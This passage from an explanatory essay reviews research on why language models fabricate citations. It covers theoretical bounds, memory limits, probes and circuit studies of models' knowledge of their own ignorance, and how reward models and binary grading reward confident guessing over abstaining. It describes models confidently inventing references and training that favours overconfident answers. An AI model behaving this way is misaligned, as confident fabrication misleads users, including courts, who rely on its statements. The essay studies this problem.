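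In the two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucinations, while repeating them early reduced hallucinations by 8–10%. Miscalibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Kalai and colleagues write that this study "largely corroborates" their theory, but it is not a fully independent check. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", which match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala.

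### Why the bound doesn't account for invented references

The singleton rate explains invented birthdays better than it explains invented references. Publishers and authors want people to notice their work, so a typical article appears on the author's web page and CV, in several indexes and in other articles' reference lists. Even an uncited article usually appears in several of these places. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect few singletons among published works, but acknowledge that references have been "a prominent source of hallucinations". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had already concluded that inventing titles is not statistically necessary, except perhaps for works that have only just come out.

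Their alternative explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training data would. They classify this as a "poor model" error, in which the data contains the answer but the model represents it badly. Counting letters is another example. Asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" each time, because it processes the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, got the right answer by first spelling the word out.

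The *Nature* article proves that some poor models must make errors. A trigram model chooses each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" it can't use an earlier "she" or "he" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Theorem 4 implies that any trigram model gets at least half of such cases wrong. There is no comparable proof for titles. The article doesn't count how many references are singletons in any training set or compare a network with a database. Its explanation for invented titles is an analogy with a known type of error, and evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

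Some theoretical support comes from Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the model has seen every fact, that the data is perfect, and that anything it hasn't seen counts as false. The only limit is memory. For a store that accepts every real title and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones, the memory needed per title is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \text{ bits}$$

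Suppose there are a million plausible false titles for every real one. A store that uses 10 bits per real title accepts one false title in 1,024, or nearly 1,000 for each real one. With 20 bits, it accepts about one. If a model has too little memory and training scores its confidence by the usual logarithmic penalty, it does best by giving high confidence to all real titles and the same high confidence to some false ones. It would score worse if it forgot some real titles or was unsure about all of them.

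That would explain why models state invented references so confidently. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small networks trained on random strings, and in pretrained models fine-tuned on artificial identifiers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. But titles are less random than ISBNs, and the theory doesn't establish how much of a large model's memory is available for them. The billions of parameters that store titles also have to store grammar, reasoning and every other kind of fact.

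*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025), the source of the earlier finding about citation counts, provides more direct evidence. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Among the 81 references that matched a real paper, the correlation between the logarithm of the paper's citation count and the reference's similarity to the real one was 0.75. References to papers with more than about 1,000 citations matched the real ones almost word for word.

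Accuracy did not level off long before 1,000 citations, which it would have done if a few mentions were enough for a model to store a reference. This is what one would expect from a model that stores references poorly. Another of Niimi's results is weaker than it looks. On a scale from 0 to 2, references with above-median citation counts averaged 1.245 and the rest averaged 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so the 19 invented references presumably all fell into the lower group. Without them, that group's average would be about 1.16, close to the upper group's. The study also covers only one model and one field, and uses citation counts as a stand-in for how often a reference appears in the training data.

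Singletons may also be more common among references than Kalai and colleagues suppose. Their argument concerns mentions of a work, but a model needs the whole reference, and many mentions leave out the title or shorten the list of authors to "et al.". Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which leaves fewer copies. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) checked about 12,000 computer science references from each of several models and found that author names were the least accurate field in every model. This is compatible with the earlier finding that invented references often carry real names. A paper's topic gives strong clues to the words in its title and suggests who might have written about the subject, but the exact set of five co-authors is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday.

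The bound is also an average over questions in the proportions found in the training data. People who ask for references often want works on narrow topics, where a much larger share of the literature may be missing from the data or appear only once. The singleton rate could therefore be low for references in general but high for those on body dysmorphic disorder, one of the topics on which GPT-4o did worst.

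Storage can't be the whole explanation either. Naser points out that models with similar designs, amounts of training data and general test scores differ greatly in how accurately they cite. Naser suggests two causes, neither of which the audit tested. Some models may have had more academic literature in their training data, and post-training may have made some more likely than others to give a reference when unsure. The first cause fits both the storage and singleton accounts, while the second lies outside pretraining.

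The idea that networks store titles poorly is plausible but not well established. A better test would use a model whose training data is public. Researchers could count how often each complete reference occurs in the data and check whether the model still gets references wrong when they occur dozens of times. If it does, the problem is storage. If the errors are mostly in references that occur once or never, the singleton account explains more of them than its proponents claim.

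### "It only predicts the next word"

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, whatever the order in which it produces the words. They reject the popular account, which often blames the fact that models write one word after another. Statistically, they argue, this is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and the penalty for a document is the sum of the penalties for its words. A model that produced whole pages at once, but learned to match the same text, would have the same lower bound on its errors.

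The argument is sound within its scope, but it explicitly leaves out computation. A model that has already written "Redundancy" as the first word of Shannon's title may have no true way to continue, but a system that could revise its draft might recover. The comparison with people shows that speaking in sequence doesn't cause hallucination, but it is limited because people don't learn to speak by matching the frequencies of billions of other people's sentences.

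### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucination, whatever its design or training. Their proof uses Cantor's method of diagonalisation. They list all possible models as the rows of a table and all possible questions as the columns, and fill in each model's answers. They then define the correct answers so that the first differs from the first model's answer to the first question, the second differs from the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question, and a further step makes each of them wrong about infinitely many.

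The proof is valid, but it has little to do with citations. It constructs a truth to contradict the models, and it doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the real world. Infinitely many errors can be very rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but very few among the first billion whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title. It also notes that another inevitability proof, based on the impossibility of predicting for every program whether it will stop, uses essentially the same argument.

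Whether a model can avoid hallucination also depends on how hallucination is defined. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each input, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is that output. Kalai and colleagues count "I don't know" as valid, so under their definition a model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. Their definition is more useful for citations, because a reader who gets no reference has not been misled.

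The "must" in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* applies only to calibrated models, and the paper warns readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Developers can give up calibration in post-training. An assistant that abstained whenever it was unsure would no longer match the frequencies of real text, but any confidence it stated in words could still be accurate.

Results differ in other idealised settings. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, describe a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan that an algorithm which sees only valid examples of an unknown language can eventually produce new strings that are all valid. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues summarises later work showing that, for many languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model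 that cited only the hundred most famous papers in each field would fail in the second way.

### How idealised is the theory?

The theory simplifies a great deal. According to Das and Srivastava, the 2024 version assumes that there are no prompts and that every statement in the training data is true. It defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training data could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. It also assumes that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be facts.

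Das and Srivastava argue that more realistic assumptions would preserve or strengthen the conclusions. This is convincing for errors in the training data, which can only add to a model's mistakes, but less convincing for the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. An unseen article by Shannon is more likely to be in the *Bell System Technical Journal* than in a nursing journal, and a model that has learned such patterns will sometimes guess correctly. The bound holds only for the part of a reference that no pattern can predict.

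They also show that the result depends not on calibration but on a simpler quantity they call innovation, the probability that a model produces statements that were not in its training data. Under the same assumptions, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem as long as the model continues to innovate. Making a model miscalibrated therefore helps only if the model then innovates less, for example by abstaining. This could be why repeating examples had opposite effects on T5-Small and the GPT-2 models, although Miao and Kearns suspect differences in how the two designs process text.

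The theorems also simplify by counting a response with one or more falsehoods as one error, so a list of 30 references with one wrong page number counts the same as a list of 30 invented references. They therefore can't predict the percentages that Naser and others measured, which are shares of individual references.

Those percentages also come from assistants that have been through post-training, while the argument for a small δ applies only to pretrained models. Post-training can make δ large, and the lower bound then allows an error rate of zero. Next-word prediction explains why a pretrained model guesses when it has no answer, but not why so many assistants still guess after post-training. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to how developers score their models.

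## What a model can tell about its own knowledge

An assistant can leave out doubtful references only if something in the network differs between the references it has learned and those it is making up. Without such a difference, rewarding it for saying "I don't know" would only make it abstain at random. If there is a difference, the assistant is failing to use information already in the network. Researchers have looked for this difference in models' answers to follow-up questions and in their activations, the numbers computed inside the network as it writes.

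### Does it exist, and who wrote it?

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested whether follow-up questions can expose invented titles. They picked 200 topics from a standard classification of computer science and had six models name five existing works on each, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact title returned nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search at least 99% of the time. By this count, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, ChatGPT 60%, and the three Llama 2 models between 66% and 77%.

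A direct query asks whether a work with a given title exists. The researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 and scored the title by the share that were "yes". An indirect query asks who wrote the work. The researchers asked this three times in separate sessions and had the same model rate how much the author lists overlapped. The idea comes from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their answers to open-ended questions.

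Invented titles get inconsistent authors because the training data doesn't link them to particular names. The model spreads its probability over many people who write on the subject, so the author lists differ between sessions. The titles it invents also vary between runs.

Agrawal and colleagues summarise each method by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For GPT-4, the simplest direct question reached 0.887 and the indirect one 0.878. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking for a paper's authors worked better than asking whether the paper existed. Neither method was much use with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama 2 models. Combining the two kinds of score gave the best result for every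 model.

Asking a model who wrote a work fails to expose an invented title that resembles a real one. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When asked three times who wrote it, the model each time named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The method also rejects real works whose authors the model hasn't learned, which may be common, since models often get author names wrong. Asking directly whether a work exists tends to miss invented titles that follow a common formula, such as "A survey on" followed by the topic.

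The researchers think a model can in this sense "know" when it is inventing a reference, and that a different way of generating text might reduce the problem without new training. The indirect method only partly supports this, because it detects invention from disagreement among three answers, and a model writing a single reference has no access to the other two. The direct question may instead work because it presents the whole title. When the program draws the first word of a title, the rest doesn't exist yet, so a model can reject a complete title that it has just produced.

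Developers have long since replaced all six models. Naser's audit and *GhostCite* both found that real references recur across runs of newer models, so disagreement between answers is still informative. Those results don't show how well newer models answer direct questions about titles they have invented.

### "Mostly know what they know"

The claim that models have usable information about their own knowledge owes much to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at Anthropic, measured two quantities, mainly in base models of up to 52 billion parameters.

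One measure is P(True), the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being right. The researchers showed the model its own answer to a question with the options "True" and "False", and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than answers in general, and the gap was wider for larger models. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also improved its judgments, mainly on tasks with short answers.

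These results depended on the format. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Models of every size also judged answers written by small models more accurately than answers written by large ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers may lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, which would make them the hardest to judge.

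In another test, they replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both fell, and the largest model chose the new option too rarely, even after seeing 20 examples. This test is closer to the problem of invented references, because the right response to a request for a paper that doesn't exist is also to reject every specific candidate.

The other quantity is P(IK), short for "I know", which predicts success before the model has proposed any answer. The researchers drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, added an extra output to the network, and trained it to predict the share of correct answers. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's predictions separated those it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUC of 0.864. On other kinds of task they were mostly much less accurate, unless training had included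 those tasks:

| Task | AUC, trained on trivia only | AUC, trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On story completion, the version trained on trivia gave nearly everything a low score. Its scores ranked the items little better than chance, and its probabilities did not match how often the model was right. The "mostly" in the paper's title is therefore fair for trivia, but it overstates how well the model can judge its own knowledge on tasks the extra output was not trained on. The study did not test references.

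P(IK) did respond sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was founded in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training for P(IK) had included no such articles.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested a model that had been through preference training. Its probabilities looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Post-training can thus distort a model's confidence without erasing the information behind it. The researchers warn that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't fix.

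### The familiar-name circuit

An extra output trained by researchers can show that a network contains information about its own accuracy, but not that the network uses that information. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced one way such information affects the answers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximation of the model from 30 million "features", components that each tend to become active for a recognisable theme, such as a sport or a first name. They then mapped how features raise or lower one another's activity, and tested the maps by changing features in the original model.

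Without the assistant format, Haiku works as a plain text predictor and continues "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is obscure, so any sport is a reasonable guess. In the assistant format, Haiku responds to the same question with an apology for not finding a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced this response to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active for almost any question put to the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names make the "can't answer" features more active.

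The name Michael Jordan, by contrast, activates features for known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers "Basketball". On this account, the model declines by default, and a familiar name overrides that default.

The researchers tested the account by manipulating the known-answer features. When they switched them on for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed them for Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave a noncommittal word such as "Underspecified".

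The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it, so the citation is corrupted rather than fabricated. The model declined when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

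Several of the known-answer features from the Jordan example were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-answer features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became active again and the model declined to name a paper. Switching the known-answer features on for Batson made the model hallucinate.

Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore has a signal for not knowing something, and the signal affects what it writes. But the signal depends partly on whether a name is familiar. Names recur in training data far more often than titles do, so a familiar name is a poor guide to whether the model has learned a title. If the mechanism is general, the most familiar names would suppress the signal even when a model has learned the title badly.

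Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language companion to the study, attributes such misfires to the model recognising a name but knowing nothing else about the person. This explanation doesn't fit the Karpathy example well, because the model had learned that Karpathy works on deep learning, which made its guess plausible. Partial knowledge of a person may be riskier than none, since it switches off the default and supplies material for a convincing guess.

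The evidence comes from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. The maps describe the approximation, which doesn't exactly match the original model. The researchers also had to change features by large amounts relative to the features' normal activity. In one test, activating the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline to answer. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found features for known and unknown names with a related technique, which supports the finding.

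### Right answers that the model doesn't give

A language model sometimes contains traces of a fact that it fails to give in its answer. The model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, to the next. Only the final hidden state sets the probabilities of the next token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for correct answers in the earlier layers when a model was about to give a wrong one.

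In one study, eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters each answered 500 factual questions, such as where a person was born. A correct answer counted as readable if a decoding method, applied to the model's middle layers, scored its first token above the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same type. Across three decoding methods, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 43% of the models' failures.

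Those percentages overstate how often the right answer was detectable, because the decoder would sometimes pick it by chance. Picking at random among nine candidates would succeed about 11% of the time, and a control decoder trained on random labels succeeded 10–15% of the time. The properly trained decoder succeeded 27–31% of the time. If it got as many right by chance as the control did, the right answer was detectable in roughly a fifth of the failures.

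The most persuasive results come from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another, such as when "Q:" replaced "Question:". Ruscio and Thompson copied the hidden state from the successful version into the later layers of the failing one. The model then produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. The model had learned these facts, but whether it produced them depended on the format. There were only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failing versions per model.

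In another test, the researchers raised the correct token's support in the final hidden state to a level typical of the model's successes. This made the correct first token the model's top choice in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was right in only 31–38%. The method can't fix the problem in practice, because using it requires already knowing the answer. The results also suggest that faint traces would help less with references than with birthplaces, because a title has many more tokens to get right after the first.

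A coding error in the first version of the paper caused the final hidden state to be processed twice. The revision corrects the numbers and withdraws the claim that model families fail in different ways. It still describes some comparisons as provisional.

### Detecting inventions as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built detectors for invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Their simplest detector, a linear probe, computes a score for each token from its hidden state near the end of the network:

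$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Here **h**<sub>i</sub> is the hidden state at token *i*. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. A citation's score is the highest score of any token in it. Calculating the score takes almost no computation beyond running the model.

To train the probes, the researchers had several models write long answers full of details, including references and discussions of court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each detail as supported or not. A second kind of detector also makes small adjustments to the network itself. For Llama 3.3 70B, the results were as follows:

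| Test material | Disagreement among ten draws (AUC) | Linear probe (AUC) | Probe with adjusted network (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The second column measures how much the meaning varies when the model repeats an answer or a passage, which is the principle behind the agreement checks described earlier. This measure does fairly well on trivia but poorly on long answers, where the hidden states are a much better guide. The mathematics result suggests that the probes may have picked up a more general sign that an answer is wrong, because their training labels marked invented details rather than faulty reasoning.

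An AUC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. When allowed to wrongly flag 10% of genuine details in long answers, the better detector caught 72% of invented ones. At those rates, in a list of 20 real and 10 invented references, it would catch about seven of the invented references, miss three and wrongly flag two real ones. The figures combine all kinds of detail, so invented citations could be easier or harder to detect.

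Errors in the labels limit how precisely anyone can measure such a detector. A human checker agreed with the labels in 42 of 50 cases (84%). In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct details.

Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to make models abstain. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the answer whenever a token's score was too high improved accuracy, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The hidden states therefore contain real but imprecise information about when the model is hallucinating.

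### Could an outsider do as well?

A detector that works on a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model has self-knowledge, because the scores might reflect something anyone could read from the text, such as how obscure the topic is. Philosophers use the term "privileged access" for the special way people know their own mental states. For example, people can tell that they are hungry without watching their own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) turns this into a test for language models, in which a model has privileged access only if it reports on its own state more accurately than another model that receives the same text.

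Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, which looked like introspection. But according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), later work found that the reports depended on the sentence's style rather than on the setting itself. A different model could infer the temperature just as well by reading the sentence.

An experiment by Obeso and colleagues raises a similar doubt. They fed one model's answers into a second model and applied a detector trained on the second model. The detector's AUC was typically within 0.02–0.04 of its AUC on the second model's own answers. The second model had no access to the computations that produced the text, so any model with similar knowledge must be able to recover most of the useful signal from the text alone. Detectors built on larger models did better, whichever model had written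 the answer.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. They tested detectors on the hidden states of Mistral 7B and of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of its size, while both processed text that Mistral had written. On a measure suited to rare events, where random guessing would score 0.005, the best detector scored 0.242 on SmolLM2's states and the best on Mistral's scored 0.221. Two simpler detectors did better on Mistral's states. The test included only 57 tokens where a hallucination began, and the study used a single training run, so the results can't establish which model's states are better for detection, but they show no clear advantage for the model that wrote the text.

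Kadavath and colleagues ran a more direct test of whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only the difficulty of the question. They trained two models of the same design on different data and compared them on trivia questions that only one of the two answered correctly:

| | Questions only model A gets right | Questions only model B gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
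| Model B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model's P(IK) was about 6 points higher on the questions it could answer itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models should have given the same questions higher scores. Some of the signal is therefore specific to each model, but that part is weak compared with the part the two models share.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, calls the evidence from other kinds of self-report mixed on whether models have privileged access to information about themselves. In an experiment by Binder and colleagues, a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that models' judgments of whether sentences are grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

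*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adds support for this, finding that models' explanations of their own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage might come from access to written-out reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

However, a model's success at predicting itself can have a simpler explanation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument that models are good at predicting whatever resembles them, and nothing resembles a model more than itself. The paper accepts that a model may benefit from access to its own learned concepts, but doesn't treat successful self-prediction as evidence that the model observes its own processing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise argues that accurate reports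 alone often can't establish introspection, and that researchers also need evidence that the internal state behind the behaviour causes the report.

A convincing test would start with references that one model can reproduce and a comparable model can't. The first model would have to judge its references better than the second model does from the same text. Changing the internal state that makes the first model reproduce a reference would also have to change its judgement in the expected direction. The experiments described here each cover part of this test. Kadavath and colleagues separated one model's knowledge from another's, but they used trivia and an extra trained output. Lindsey and colleagues changed internal states and saw the model decline or answer accordingly, but they had no comparison model.

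For catching false citations, a signal that an outside model can detect is as useful as self-knowledge, so someone with only that goal doesn't need to settle whether the model that wrote the text has self-knowledge. Using an outside model also lets the checker choose a stronger one than the model that wrote the text.

### Asking "is this case real?"

Users can't see hidden states, so many ask the assistant whether a citation is genuine, as a lawyer in the *Mata* case did. Without retrieval, the assistant can't look the citation up. The same network that produced the citation also produces the reply, so a "yes" shows only that "yes" was a likely continuation.

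The reply is somewhat informative, as GPT-4's AUC of 0.887 shows. But Agrawal and colleagues got that figure by sampling ten answers per title, whereas a user normally asks once and gets a single "yes" or "no". They also warn that some chat models strongly favour one answer for certain phrasings of a question. Kadavath and colleagues add that a model typically has no explicit way to tell its own text from text that someone else supplied. When the question follows a legal argument built on the case, the model continues from that argument as well as the question.

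Even a fairly good check can easily miss an invented citation when a document contains several. Suppose an assistant, asked whether a case exists, says "yes" for 95% of real cases and 25% of invented ones. If a brief cites two invented cases and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 44% (1 − 0.75 × 0.75). Repeating the question helps only if the error is random. If the assistant has a stable false association, as GPT-4 had between an invented textbook title and Hillier and Lieberman, it may give the same wrong answer every time.

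Nobody has traced the familiar-name circuit in legal citations, but it may cause a further weakness there. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* is an invented case that names a real airline. If familiar names suppress the "can't answer" response in this setting too, the assistant will be least likely to reject the most convincing inventions.

A better check is to ask the model, in several new sessions, for a detail the citation doesn't contain, such as the judge or the authors. Inconsistent answers are a good reason to doubt the citation, but consistent ones don't prove that the work exists. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods only partly reliable and too expensive for practical use, and they acknowledge that searching a publication index would be more accurate.

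## Why later training and scoring reward guessing

A pretrained model guesses because it matches text in which people usually give an answer, as the pretraining theorems describe. Post-training could change that, since developers choose what to reward and the network contains at least a rough signal of which answers are doubtful, but many assistants still guess. One possible reason is that raters mark down hedged responses. Another is that most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

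### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

Evidence that post-training can harm calibration goes back to 2023, when OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points before reinforcement learning and 7.4 afterwards. The two versions scored about the same on multiple-choice exam questions, so the training changed the model's confidence more than its knowledge.

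The later version also did much better on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Post-training therefore removed some false answers but made the model's probabilities less reliable.

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that models lose calibration because reinforcement learning and preference training don't use the same penalty as pretraining and instruction tuning. Pretraining tends to remove miscalibration because doing so lowers that penalty on average.

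Rewarding correct answers can even make a model's answers suggest more confidence than is justified. Suppose a model gives volume 30 a probability of 60% and volume 29 a probability of 40%, and these match its real chances of being right. If it samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always writes "30", it is right 60% of the time. Training that rewards only correctness therefore favours always writing "30", in which case 50 repeated draws would all agree and suggest a confidence of 100%.

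Models are not always overconfident. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason step by step through mathematics problems, the models were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual runs made mistakes and reached a different answer.

Some of the damage can also be repaired. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that uses a small pretrained model to adjust a post-trained model's confidence. With Gemma 3 12B as the pretrained model, GPT-4o's expected calibration error fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

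### What raters and reward models prefer

In a common form of preference training, developers train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which of two responses a rater would choose. They then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedging, the assistant can learn to avoid it.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a dislike of hedging in four public datasets used to train a reward model. Expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. The raters tended to avoid hedging, but they didn't favor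 displays of certainty.

The reward model had a much stronger bias. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The replies contained no answer, so the differences came from the wording alone.

The figures for human raters are harder to interpret because hedged answers may be less accurate. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chatbots to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. Even a rater who cared only about accuracy would therefore choose hedged answers less often.

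Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, avoided this problem by comparing two copies of the same response, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3. Two response-scoring models consistently ranked the copy with the higher number first, even when raters had rejected the response.

Leng and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Before preference training, the ratings were spread over the scale, and afterwards most were near the top. To test whether the reward model was responsible, they retrained one to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. When they used it to train Llama 3 8B, expected calibration error on school mathematics problems was 6.44 points lower than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher.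 Calibration was worse in a control run that used the same requests for confidence scores with the ordinary reward model. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can cause overconfidence, although the experiments covered only small models and confidence stated as a number.

Models' reluctance to hedge matters because people take plain statements as confident. In a trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants saw the opening of an AI system's reply and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer later. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the reply was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

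### The arithmetic of guessing

Raters' preferences explain only part of this, because a test can favour guessing even when nobody judges the wording. Under binary grading, a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

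Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes about the right answer. At least one answer must have a positive chance of being marked right, so abstaining is never the best choice. The proof is short and doesn't depend on how the model works.

A penalty for errors changes the result. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and an abstention still scores 0, answering is worthwhile only when

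$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

Here *t* is the correctness threshold. To set a particular threshold, the examiner uses a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (The preprint misprints the second penalty as 2, which would put the threshold at about 0.67.)

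A half-remembered case citation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of naming the right case, and if the name is right, a 60% chance of also getting the volume and page right. The full citation then has a 57% chance of being correct. If the grader accepts either the name alone or the full citation, but penalises any error, the average scores are:

| Threshold | Penalty | Full citation | Name alone | "I don't know" |
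|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.72 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

At every threshold in the table, the model scores highest by naming the case and leaving out the volume and page numbers. If the grader instead uses binary grading and accepts only complete citations, the name alone earns nothing and the full citation earns 0.57 on average. The model then scores highest by filling in a volume and page that it has a 40% chance of getting wrong.

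The example also shows a weakness of a flat penalty. It deducts as much for a real case with a wrong page number as for an invented case, although the first is usually a nuisance and the second can mislead a court. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't distinguish minor errors from serious ones.

Some human exams, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams, deduct marks for wrong answers, as earlier versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues propose that AI tests do the same and state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. One model can then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. If the threshold isn't stated, a model that abstains often will do best under heavy penalties and one that guesses often under light penalties, and developers will disagree about which penalty is fair.

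### What popular benchmarks count

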